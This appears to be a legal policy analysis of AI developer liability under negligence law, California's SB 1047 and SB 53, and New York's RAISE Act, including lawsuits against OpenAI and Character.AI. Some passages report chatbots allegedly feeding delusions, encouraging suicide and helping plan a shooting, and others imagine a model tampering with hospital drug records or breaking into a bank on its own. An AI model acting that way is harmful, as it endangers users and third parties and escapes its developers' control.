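Uncertainty about the probability of an attack matters less when a precaution is cheap. Suppose the developer already has good filters and could switch them on everywhere for $100,000. If the filters would remove four-fifths of the risk of a $10 billion disaster, the developer breaches its duty of care by leaving them off whenever the probability of that disaster is above 1 in 80,000. The victims' families carry the burden of proof, so they would do better to look for a cheap precaution the developer skipped than to argue about that probability.

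Whether a precaution is reasonable depends partly on the benefits it takes away. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would cost little to build, but it would also stop people from using the model to develop vaccines. Ramakrishnan sees it as an advantage of negligence law that courts can consider benefits to society at large. He thinks developers might hold back useful abilities if they had to pay for all the harm their models did, however careful they had been.

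Juries rarely do any of this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful for explaining why a precaution seems worth taking than for reaching a verdict.

### Foreseeable harm and industry custom

A developer has to guard only against harm that a reasonable developer could foresee. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not who will carry out an attack or exactly how. A developer's own safety reports can show that a harm was foreseeable. After concluding in its September 2026 system card that its model could meaningfully help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic could hardly call an attack with such a weapon unforeseeable.

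But not every foreseeable risk is unreasonable. Fathom writes in an explanation of developers' duties that people are liable only for "objectively unreasonable risk-taking". Anyone who drives to work creates a foreseeable risk of killing a pedestrian, but that alone does not make them negligent.

A developer can fail to take reasonable care even if it did what every other company did. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand found these owners liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, likewise notes that American courts ask what practice is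 reasonable, not merely what is common.

If every AI company tested its models only in a chat window, and an attacker connected one of those models to laboratory software, the company that built it could not show reasonable care by pointing to the others' testing. This matters more in AI than in most industries because a handful of companies build the most capable models, so three or four of them can change the industry's custom by cutting their testing to keep up with one another.

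Doctors are the main exception, because courts have traditionally let the medical profession set its own standard of care. Some of the scholars Ramakrishnan cites want a professional standard for AI developers, modelled on the one for doctors. That would make the law more predictable for companies, but it could also give them more say over how careful they have to be.

### The duties in the final bill

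Section 22603 of the enrolled bill combines duties of care with others that are stricter. These are the main ones:

| What the developer must do | When | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft and misuse | Before training | Reasonable protections, appropriate to the risk, including from highly skilled attackers |
| Be able to shut down the model and the copies it controls | Before training | No exception for reasonable efforts |
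| Write a safety and security protocol | Before training | The protections in it must amount to reasonable care |
| Ensure that staff follow the protocol as written | From before training onwards | No exception for reasonable efforts |
| Assess whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm | Before release | The planned testing procedure must take reasonable care |
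| Record the tests and their results | Before release | As far as reasonably possible, in enough detail for others to repeat them |
| Put safeguards in place | Before release | Reasonable care |
| Make the model's actions traceable to it | Before release | Reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible |
| Not release the model if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | At release and afterwards | Prohibition |

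"Release" is shorthand here, because the last five duties also apply before the developer uses the model itself for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law. A company that used an untested model to write its own software would have broken the bill's rules even without selling the model.

The protocol must describe how the tests account for post-training modifications. It must also address the possibility that somebody could use the model to make such modifications, or to create another covered model, in a way that leads to critical harm. Its requirements must be objective and specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer has met them. A promise to "test thoroughly for biological risks" would probably be too vague, but a promise that two outside biologists will spend four weeks testing a version of the model that answers every question would probably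 be specific enough.

The duty on attribution is meant to help investigators after an attack. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can keep logs that show which conversation produced the plan. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot log what people do with their copies, and the words "to the extent reasonably possible" would have excused it from doing so.

Section 22606(b) lists four factors for a court to consider in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care:

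1. The quality of its protocol.
2. How faithfully it followed the protocol.
3. Whether the protocol, as written and as carried out, was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models.
4. How well and how rigorously it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

Suppose two companies get the same unclear biological test result. One brings in outside biologists, tests a copy of the model that does not refuse questions, blocks the most worrying requests and writes everything down. The other notes that the result was inconclusive and releases the model on schedule. Neither knows whether its model is dangerous, but on these factors the first company would probably have taken reasonable care and the second would not, even if their models were equally risky.

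The bill calls the factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could compare a developer with others in the industry and still decide that the whole industry was careless, as *The T.J. Hooper* allows.

The last factor would also have reduced a weakness of ordinary negligence law. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, since whatever they find may become evidence against them. Under SB 1047, a court would have counted a rigorous investigation in the developer's favour, although the developer would still have had to worry about the findings.

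### Could a careful developer break the ban on release?

Section 22603(c) forbids release if "there is an unreasonable risk" that the model, or a derivative of it, will cause or materially enable critical harm. This is not a duty of care, because it does not refer to what the developer knew or how hard it tried.

A developer could test its model thoroughly, hire good outside experts and estimate the chance of critical harm at one in a million, when a weakness that none of them could have found makes the true chance one in fifty. Read literally, the ban would have applied on the day of release, because the risk was there whether or not anyone could detect it. The drafting supports this reading, since lawmakers wrote "take reasonable care" into the duties on safeguards and attribution just above the ban but left the phrase out of the ban itself. The four factors would not have helped the developer,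 because they concern only whether it took reasonable care.

The other reading starts from negligence law, which judges whether a risk is unreasonable by what a sensible person could have known at the time. On that view, a danger that nobody could have detected does not make a release unreasonable. This reading also fits Calvin's explanation of the August amendments, that developers cannot foresee every potential harm.

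A court would probably have preferred the negligence reading, because judges tend to give a phrase from the common law its common-law meaning. But this is arguable, because in federal chemical law "unreasonable risk" describes the chemical, regardless of the manufacturer's good faith. The two readings differ only until somebody discovers the weakness. After that, a developer that kept offering the model would have broken the ban under either reading.

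A developer could also take every available precaution and still leave too much risk. Suppose that even with the best available filters and monitoring, a model's expected harm is $2 billion and its expected benefit to the world is $500 million. The developer has taken reasonable care over its safeguards, but it should not release the model. The Hand formula gives the same answer if holding the model back counts as a precaution whose burden is the $500 million in lost benefits. The ban would have mattered most in cases like this, because a duty to install good safeguards does not determine what a developer must do when those safeguards are not enough.

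A company that released a harmless model without assessing it would have complied with the ban but breached its duty to assess the model.

### What changed in August 2024

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care made the standard for a developer's protocol depend on how carefully the developer had acted, rather than how confident it could be. A developer that had done everything sensible but still lacked good grounds for confidence would have failed the old standard but could have met the new one. Gaps in the science of testing no longer counted against a developer unless a reasonable developer would have filled them.

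Besides the unpredictability of models, Calvin said the change made clear that the bill focused on testing and reducing risk, and that it used the most common standard in existing liability law. The same amendments added the list of four factors, so the bill required less of developers while specifying in more detail how courts should judge them.

Brookings suspects that a misunderstanding also played a part. Opponents said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, and researchers at Caltech called this degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Such certainty was indeed impossible, but the bill at the time expressly did not require it. In Brookings' view, reasonable assurance probably demanded more care and confidence than the final standard but was less established in law. The change therefore probably reduced rigour and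 increased legal certainty.

That seems right, though the loss of rigour is easy to exaggerate because the bill kept its ban on release. Brookings thought another August amendment, which limited when the state could sue, mattered more.

Supporters of the final text, in turn, sometimes understated what it required of developers. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that under reasonable care "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". This is true in that the state would have had to prove carelessness, but a developer that went to court without test results or any record of why it thought its model was safe enough would have done badly on at least two of the four factors.

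### Is reasonable care too vague?

After the August amendments, Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asked SC Media, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" A court would have done so in a lawsuit by the Attorney General, but Grace's worry about what "reasonable care" means in practice is serious. Eight members of Congress argued in a letter to Newsom that the bill was "premature" because nobody had yet developed standard safety frameworks for AI models. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* makes a similar point about software in general, where lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims because the standard of care is hard to define.

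Like Brookings, Thezvi replies that existing law already required reasonable care, and adds that the alternatives are worse. The government could dictate every test and precaution, but its rules would soon be out of date, or it could make developers pay for any harm, however careful they had been.

The vagueness of "reasonable care" predates SB 1047. If a model had caused deaths in 2024, a jury might have had to decide what a reasonable developer would have done even without the bill, and it would have had no list of factors to consider. Under the bill, developers would also have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

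The centuries of precedent that Brookings mentions are a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody knows what reasonable care means for a frontier model, because they concern things like carts, cars and surgery. They establish that a driver must look before turning, but not how many weeks of biological testing are enough. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, supports both sides. It finds that the general duty of care applies to AI developers by default, and that those who neglect the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to lawsuits. But in passages reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), it also explains that juries apply reasonable care case by case, which makes liability hard to predict. How courts will treat a developer when somebody else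 misuses its model is especially uncertain, and the answer may differ from state to state.

The duty in SB 1047 differed somewhat from the existing duty under negligence law. It would have applied before anyone was hurt and covered some purely financial losses, so developers would have had to work out in advance what reasonable care meant for some harms that existing law hardly covers.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, began a project in October 2024 to set out principles for liability when AI causes harm. Ramakrishnan, who is working on the project, also co-wrote the RAND report and the 2024 article on developers' existing duties, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups of scholars.

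### Negligence claims against chatbot developers

The first major cases involve chatbots and individual deaths rather than mass casualties. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her teenage son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida denied almost all of the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a joint statement by the Center for Humane Technology and one of the mother's lawyers. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the judge did not decide whether anyone had been careless. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, and no jury decided what reasonable care required.

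The Garcia ruling drew attention to whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Ordinary negligence covers services too, so Futurism's report that services escape product liability claims, "including claims of negligence", is misleading. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers, whereas no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. The classification still matters to plaintiffs because the seller of a defective product can be liable without having been careless.

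Most of the later cases are against OpenAI. A San Francisco court consolidated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) relays a breakdown of eight of the cases from one side's motion. Five of the eight are about deaths, including the deaths of two minors, and four use a theory called negligence per se.

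Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish a breach of the duty of care, so a jury need not decide what a reasonable company would have done. If SB 1047 had become law, victims of an AI disaster might have used it this way. Only the state could have sued under the bill itself, but the bill expressly preserved people's rights under other laws.

In a case from April 2026, a woman tried to show that harm was foreseeable by pointing to a specific warning she had given OpenAI. She alleged that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. According to the complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she gave OpenAI his name, described what he was doing and asked it to step in, but it did not. She argues that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care by designing GPT-4o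 to put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI says it suspended the man's account on 8 April, a day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered that the account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was an emergency measure and did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. If the case goes further, much may depend on when OpenAI received the warning.

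Foreseeability is also central to a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied in October 2026 that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company either, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Of these cases, this one is closest to the situation SB 1047 was meant to address, in which a person commits a violent crime with a model's help. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, victims of a much larger attack could face the same obstacle.

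*Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions about her. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the case while similar ones went ahead in state court. The ruling was procedural, but the judge observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, the Daily Journal reported. By that reasoning, evidence that a developer knew its chatbot could worsen suicidal thoughts would not show that it could foresee a biological attack.

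State governments have mostly taken another approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. A state that sues over a false claim has less need to establish what a careful developer would have done. Iowa also brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is closer to SB 1047's concerns. The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

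Plaintiffs in such cases have to find out what went on inside the company, which is slow and expensive. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by urging a child to commit suicide, a jury should be allowed to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. The rule would suit many of the chatbot cases, and also a case where a model broke into a bank on its own. It would help less after a biological attack, because a model that explained virology papers to the attacker may have been working as its developer intended.

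## When the state could act under SB 1047

The chatbot lawsuits all followed deaths or other injuries, because a negligence claim requires damage. A legislature can enforce the same standard of care earlier, for example by letting officials sue a developer that releases a model without sensible safeguards. It can also set a much stricter standard but have officials check compliance only after a disaster. How careful a developer must be and when the state may act are therefore separate choices. Together, the March 2024 version of SB 1047 and the enrolled bill contained all four combinations of reasonable care or a stricter standard with enforcement before or after harm.

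| Standard | The state can act before harm | The state can act only once there is harm or an imminent threat |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety (March 2024) | Fine a developer that skipped its safety duties because of an unreasonable safety finding | Order the developer to delete a model that the finding wrongly cleared |
| Reasonable care (enrolled bill) | Order a developer to add the safeguards that a careful company would have had | Fine a developer whose missing safeguards led to an injury |

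Under the March version, developers certified their own findings and no official had to approve them, so compliance with the strict standard could go unchecked. The company with the unclear biological test result could have convinced itself that a positive safety determination was justified and released its model. If nobody in government doubted the finding, an attack might have been the first sign of the mistake.

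### The division, perjury and deletion

The March version would have created a Frontier Model Division, paid for partly by fees on developers, inside California's Department of Technology. Its staff would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published anonymised reports of safety incidents and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The staff could not have blocked a release or fined anyone themselves.

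The division's real power would have been over standards, because a developer without a positive safety determination would have had to "implement" the division's guidance before training a model. The enrolled bill gave some of the division's work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, and only required developers to "consider" that agency's guidance.

Under the March version's enforcement section, which the California Legislature's April text kept, the Attorney General "shall" sue if there is reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking the law. The enrolled bill uses "may" instead, which gives the Attorney General more discretion.

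SB 1047 originally required developers to certify some of their findings under penalty of perjury, which caused more alarm than it deserved. An honest mistake would not have been perjury, as Wiener told critics. Brookings reports that one of them, Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The August amendments replaced the certifications with "statements of compliance", which carried no new criminal penalty. Brookings doubted that this made much difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are rarer still. The threat of a perjury charge might still have made an executive read the document more carefully before signing it.

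The most drastic remedy was a court order to destroy a model and its weights, which a court could have issued only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The same condition applied to ordinary injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. It did not apply to fines, so the state could have fined a developer for poor safety practices that had hurt nobody.

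On a literal reading, the condition did not apply to an order for a full shutdown either, because that remedy was in a separate paragraph. A court could then have shut a model down before any danger was imminent, but could not have issued a milder injunction to repair it. The Senate Judiciary Committee read the condition as covering shutdowns and damages too. That rule is more sensible, but the text doesn't support it.

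### Compliance statements and audits

Under the enrolled bill, the state would learn what developers were doing through documents and private auditors. A developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first using or releasing a covered model, and another every year while the model remained in use. Like the March version's annual certifications, these statements had to assess the model's dangers and the risk that the safety protocol would fall short. They also had to explain how the signing officer had checked the company's compliance.

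From 1 January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor, with access to unredacted documents, would have reported any violations, recommended improvements and judged whether the company's internal controls worked. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report, and the Attorney General could have demanded the full version.

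The bill's audit provisions became stricter over time. The March version mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate", while the amendments in the California State Assembly's June analysis would have required them from 2028.

The bill did not require developers to follow an auditor's recommendations, but an audit report that a company had ignored its own protocol would have given the Attorney General initial evidence for a case. The bill also protected employees who told the state about violations, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law.

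The duty to write assessments might not have survived in court. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law firm's note on the bill, warns that the duty might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to speak. A federal appeals court had just ruled against similar duties in two other California laws. Without the assessments, the Attorney General would have found it harder to discover a violation before it hurt anyone.

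### When the state could fine a developer

Section 22606(a) of the enrolled bill lists what the Attorney General could obtain by suing. Its first paragraph provides for a fine on developers for violations that kill or injure somebody, damage property or lead to its theft, or constitute "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The fine applies only to violations that occur in 2026 or later.

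The paragraph does not mention critical harm, so a single injury could have been enough for the state to act. Suppose a developer never built the shutdown capability that the bill required. Its model starts altering a hospital's drug records, staff need six hours to stop it, and one patient falls ill from a wrong dose. This harm falls far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but the state could still have fined the developer if it could show that the missing shutdown capability caused the illness.

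The theft from Binance was probably not a critical harm, but theft is on the bill's list of harms that can lead to a fine, whoever the victim is. The state could have sought a fine if the hijacked tool had run on a covered model and the model's developer had violated the bill in a way that caused the theft.

Even the theft of a developer's own model weights might have allowed the state to act. The bill refers to bodily harm "to another human" but does not specify whose property must be stolen, so a developer could arguably have been fined if its poor security let a thief copy its model.

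Thezvi's short summary of the bill is therefore too narrow in limiting fines to violations that lead to critical harm. His list of the August changes is closer to the bill's text, since it refers only to actual harm or imminent risk.

The bill does not define "imminent risk or threat to public safety". "Imminent" presumably applies to both "risk" and "threat", because otherwise almost any failure to control a dangerous model would count as a "threat". On either reading, the state could have acted against a developer that had published the weights of a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. If a developer had only skipped a round of tests, the state would have had to show that the omission was itself an imminent danger, which it could hardly have done without knowing what the tests would have found.

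Even if no harm resulted, the state could have fined auditors who recklessly broke the auditing rules and operators of large computing clusters who failed to check their customers' identities. Fines were capped at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations. Oddly, the state could not have fined a developer merely for refusing to hire an auditor.

### Injunctions before harm

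Section 22606(a) opens by letting the Attorney General sue "for a violation of this chapter". A separate paragraph covers injunctions and reads in full "Injunctive or declaratory relief". Neither passage requires harm or imminent risk.

A fine did not require critical harm, and a suit for an injunction did not require harm of any kind. Brookings got both points wrong when it wrote that the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. Gibson Dunn got the second point wrong by applying the condition on fines to all of the Attorney General's suits. *California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024) also wrongly states that the state could sue only after a model had caused harm.

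Other readers at the time correctly understood that the state could act without waiting for harm. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) complained that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill "before any harm has occurred". The Future of Life Institute gave the example of a court ordering a developer to fix a glaring vulnerability before it could go on selling its model.

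The March version of the bill let the state fine a developer before any harm occurred, but required harm or an imminent threat for an injunction. The August amendments reversed these conditions, so in the enrolled bill the fine, not the injunction, required harm or an imminent threat.

Injunctions would not have been easy to get. Calvin wrote that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". Releasing a model that could help a terrorist would meet that bar because any resulting deaths could not be undone, but publishing a safety protocol two months late probably would not.

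The bar may have been somewhat lower for the state than Calvin suggests. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county sought to enforce an ordinance that expressly provided for injunctions. California's Supreme Court held that if a government in that position will probably win its case, courts should presume that waiting would harm the public more than a temporary order would harm the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave harm, and an AI company forced to withdraw its main product could probably show that.

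The careless company described earlier noted its inconclusive biological result and released the model on schedule. Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order proper testing, or to suspend the release until the company had done it. The state would have had to prove that a reasonable developer would have tested further, but not that the model was dangerous. It would also have had to persuade the judge that waiting risked irreparable injury, which is a fairly strong argument when the risk involves biological weapons.

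Calvin notes that the final bill no longer names shutdown or deletion as remedies. But Section 22606(a) ends by allowing "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge might still have ordered either in an extreme case.

### How large the fines could be

The enrolled bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for any later violation at 30 percent. A newly trained model was covered only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the caps for such models started just above $10 million and $30 million. The March version applied the same percentages to the whole cost of developing the model except labour, so its caps could have been higher.

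A $10 million fine is 2 percent of the $500 million in damage at which many harms counted as critical, and a $30 million fine is 6 percent. A first fine could reach $500 million only if the developer had spent $5 billion on computing power.

A developer might have broken several duties at once, for example by failing to test its model, installing no safeguards and releasing it despite an unreasonable risk. If a court counted these as three violations, the cap for the $100 million model would have been $10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the other two, or $70 million in total. The bill does not make clear whether "subsequent" violations include those committed together.

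The fine depended on what the model cost to train rather than on the damage, but the Attorney General could also recover damages, which would grow with the harm. A $10 million fine could have added just 2% to damages of $500 million, or been fifty times as large as damages of $200,000. Fines therefore mattered most in small accidents and near misses. When a violation had created an imminent danger but hurt nobody, there might have been no damages to recover.

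Courts could also have awarded punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. If related companies had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability, for example by placing a model in a subsidiary with no money, a court could have made all of them pay.

### Anthropic's case against acting before harm

Many of the August changes followed a 23 July letter in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The company objected to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could sue for large penalties over the quality of a safety plan when nothing had gone wrong.

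Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Officials with no experience building frontier models would probably do worse, and companies might have to follow rules that did not improve safety.

Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety plan but letting them decide its contents. If shortcomings in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had carried out the attack. In its letter, Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer can't realistically stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so has a duty to try.

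The letter accepted enforcement before harm occurred in three situations: when a company failed to produce, publish or follow a plan, when it made materially false statements about the plan, and when there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

The final bill was in some ways more lenient on fines than Anthropic's proposal. A company that published no plan would have fallen under Anthropic's first exception, but the state could not have fined it under section 22606(a)(1) unless there was harm or an imminent threat. The bill was stricter on injunctions, because the state could have sought one over the quality of a developer's precautions as well as over a missing plan.

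| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the enrolled bill did |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to the three situations | Limited most fines on developers, but not injunctions |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but moved some of its work to the Government Operations Agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
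| Replace deletion with keeping a few highly secure copies | Dropped the reference to deletion, without adding the alternative |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Remove the customer checks for computing clusters | Kept them |
| Remove the catch-all from the definition of critical harm | Kept it |

Crouse (2024) reports in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that Wiener said the amendments did not include everything Anthropic wanted but addressed its "core concerns". In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own version. The company now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

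In its August letter, Anthropic raised concerns about audits as well as injunctions. The Government Operations Agency's advice on safety plans was optional, but its regulations for auditors were binding, and auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duties of reasonable care. An auditor would therefore have had to judge whether a developer was being careful enough long before any court did. Anthropic expected this to work out but found the wording ambiguous. The concern has some basis, although an auditor could only write a critical report and could not make the developer change anything.

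### What supporters thought the bill had lost

Brookings wrote that the new limit on lawsuits "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha, who run a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had admired the February version but thought lobbyists had since turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They compared the change to holding an oil company responsible for negligent drilling only after a spill.

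The comparison fails for injunctions, because the state could have gone to court to stop the drilling, but it works better for fines. An injunction makes a company do what it should have done, but doesn't punish it for the delay. Suppose proper testing costs $3 million and a developer that skips it has a 50% chance of getting caught. Under the March version, with a fine of $10 million, skipping the tests would have cost $5 million on average, more than running them. Under the enrolled bill, if nobody had been hurt and no danger was imminent, a developer that got caught would mainly have had to run the tests late and perhaps pay the state's legal fees.

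Thezvi agreed that the compromises with Anthropic weakened the bill's protections somewhat, but still called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He put more weight on public disclosure, since outsiders could read a developer's plan and test results and press the developer to improve them.

Publicity and injunctions both depend on somebody noticing a problem while it is still going on. When Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, nobody outside the company knew. If SB 1047 had been in force and the company's protocol had promised those filters, leaving them off would have broken the duty to implement the protocol as written. But Anthropic had fixed the problem by the time it became public, so an injunction would have had little left to correct, and the enrolled bill did not allow a fine without harm or an imminent threat.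 The March version would have allowed one. Under the enrolled bill, the annual audit would have been the best chance to catch the problem earlier.

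## Duties to publish a safety plan and powers to block a release

The state laws that followed SB 1047 dropped its duty of reasonable care but kept its requirement to publish a safety plan. The laws passed in California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Developers do not have to prove that their models are safe, and courts do not decide whether a plan was careful enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones that followed existing industry practice became law.

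In 2026, lawmakers turned to another arrangement, in which the government can stop a model it considers too dangerous. This power need not require the developer to show anything before release. How strict it is depends mostly on what officials must establish before using it and whether they must first persuade a judge.

### A plan the developer writes itself

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group to propose a policy framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls a "pared-down successor" to SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

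California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework", which serves the same purpose as SB 1047's safety and security protocol.

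The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's list of what the framework must cover. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model may have reached one, and how it reviews those safeguards before deciding to release the model. The framework must also cover outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Neither state's law specifies what the thresholds should be or which safeguards are enough.

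Suppose the company with the unclear biological test result has promised in its framework to treat inconclusive tests as positive. If it releases the model without extra safeguards, it breaks the law. If the framework instead requires safeguards only after a test clearly shows danger, the same release is lawful. SB 53 therefore lets the developer decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result, whereas a rule requiring proof of safety before release would count that result against the developer.

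By the day it releases a model, a developer must publish a transparency report on it, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. Because a company can publish on release day, outsiders may get no time to object. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

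If a company breaks these rules, the Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The state has to prove that the company failed to publish a document, failed to report an incident, made a false statement or did not follow its own framework. That is usually easier than proving negligence, because the state does not have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. But under SB 53 the state cannot act against a company for writing a weak plan if the company follows it.

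Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. A company that promises four weeks of outside testing and does three has plainly broken its promise, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and does one week might never face a penalty. The fines are also small enough that a company could save money by skipping $3 million of promised testing, even if it knew that the state would find out, unless a court counted several violations.

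The rule on false statements comes closest to a standard of care. Both states' laws excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms until April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. If Anthropic had publicly stated during those months that the filters ran everywhere, it would have needed to show good grounds for believing so.

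A developer can also change its plan. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that companies are bound only by their own commitments and that nobody systematically checks whether they keep them. If a new model fails the company's own test for release, the company could raise the threshold, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The public would see the change, as it could when Anthropic redefined its biological threshold, but SB 53 does not let the state reject a justification for being unconvincing.

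### New York's ban on risky releases

New York came closest to reviving SB 1047's ban on release. Under the first text of the RAISE Act, a large developer could not release a frontier model when the release itself would pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it in 2026, and the amendments removed the ban.

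The amending act of 27 March 2026 replaced the whole article that contained the ban with one that has no such prohibition, as Cooley confirms. Lawmakers also dropped the annual audit and a section protecting whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. ARI had argued that New York's bill was better than SB 53 because it required reasonable safeguards and prohibited unreasonably risky releases, but four months after ARI's paper, New York had adopted most of SB 53 instead.

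The phrase "due care" remains in New York's amended RAISE Act, but only in the legislature's statement of purpose, where it creates no duty. A separate section preserves duties under other laws, so a New York developer must still take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, but the state cannot fine a developer under the RAISE Act for failing to do so.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before it can build, release or run a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so a developer can meet it without offering any evidence about its model.

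New York's version is stricter than California's in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office probably could not use that power to restore the ban on release, since lawmakers had just repealed it. Early drafts of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions, but the final version only lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

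### Illinois and the outside audit

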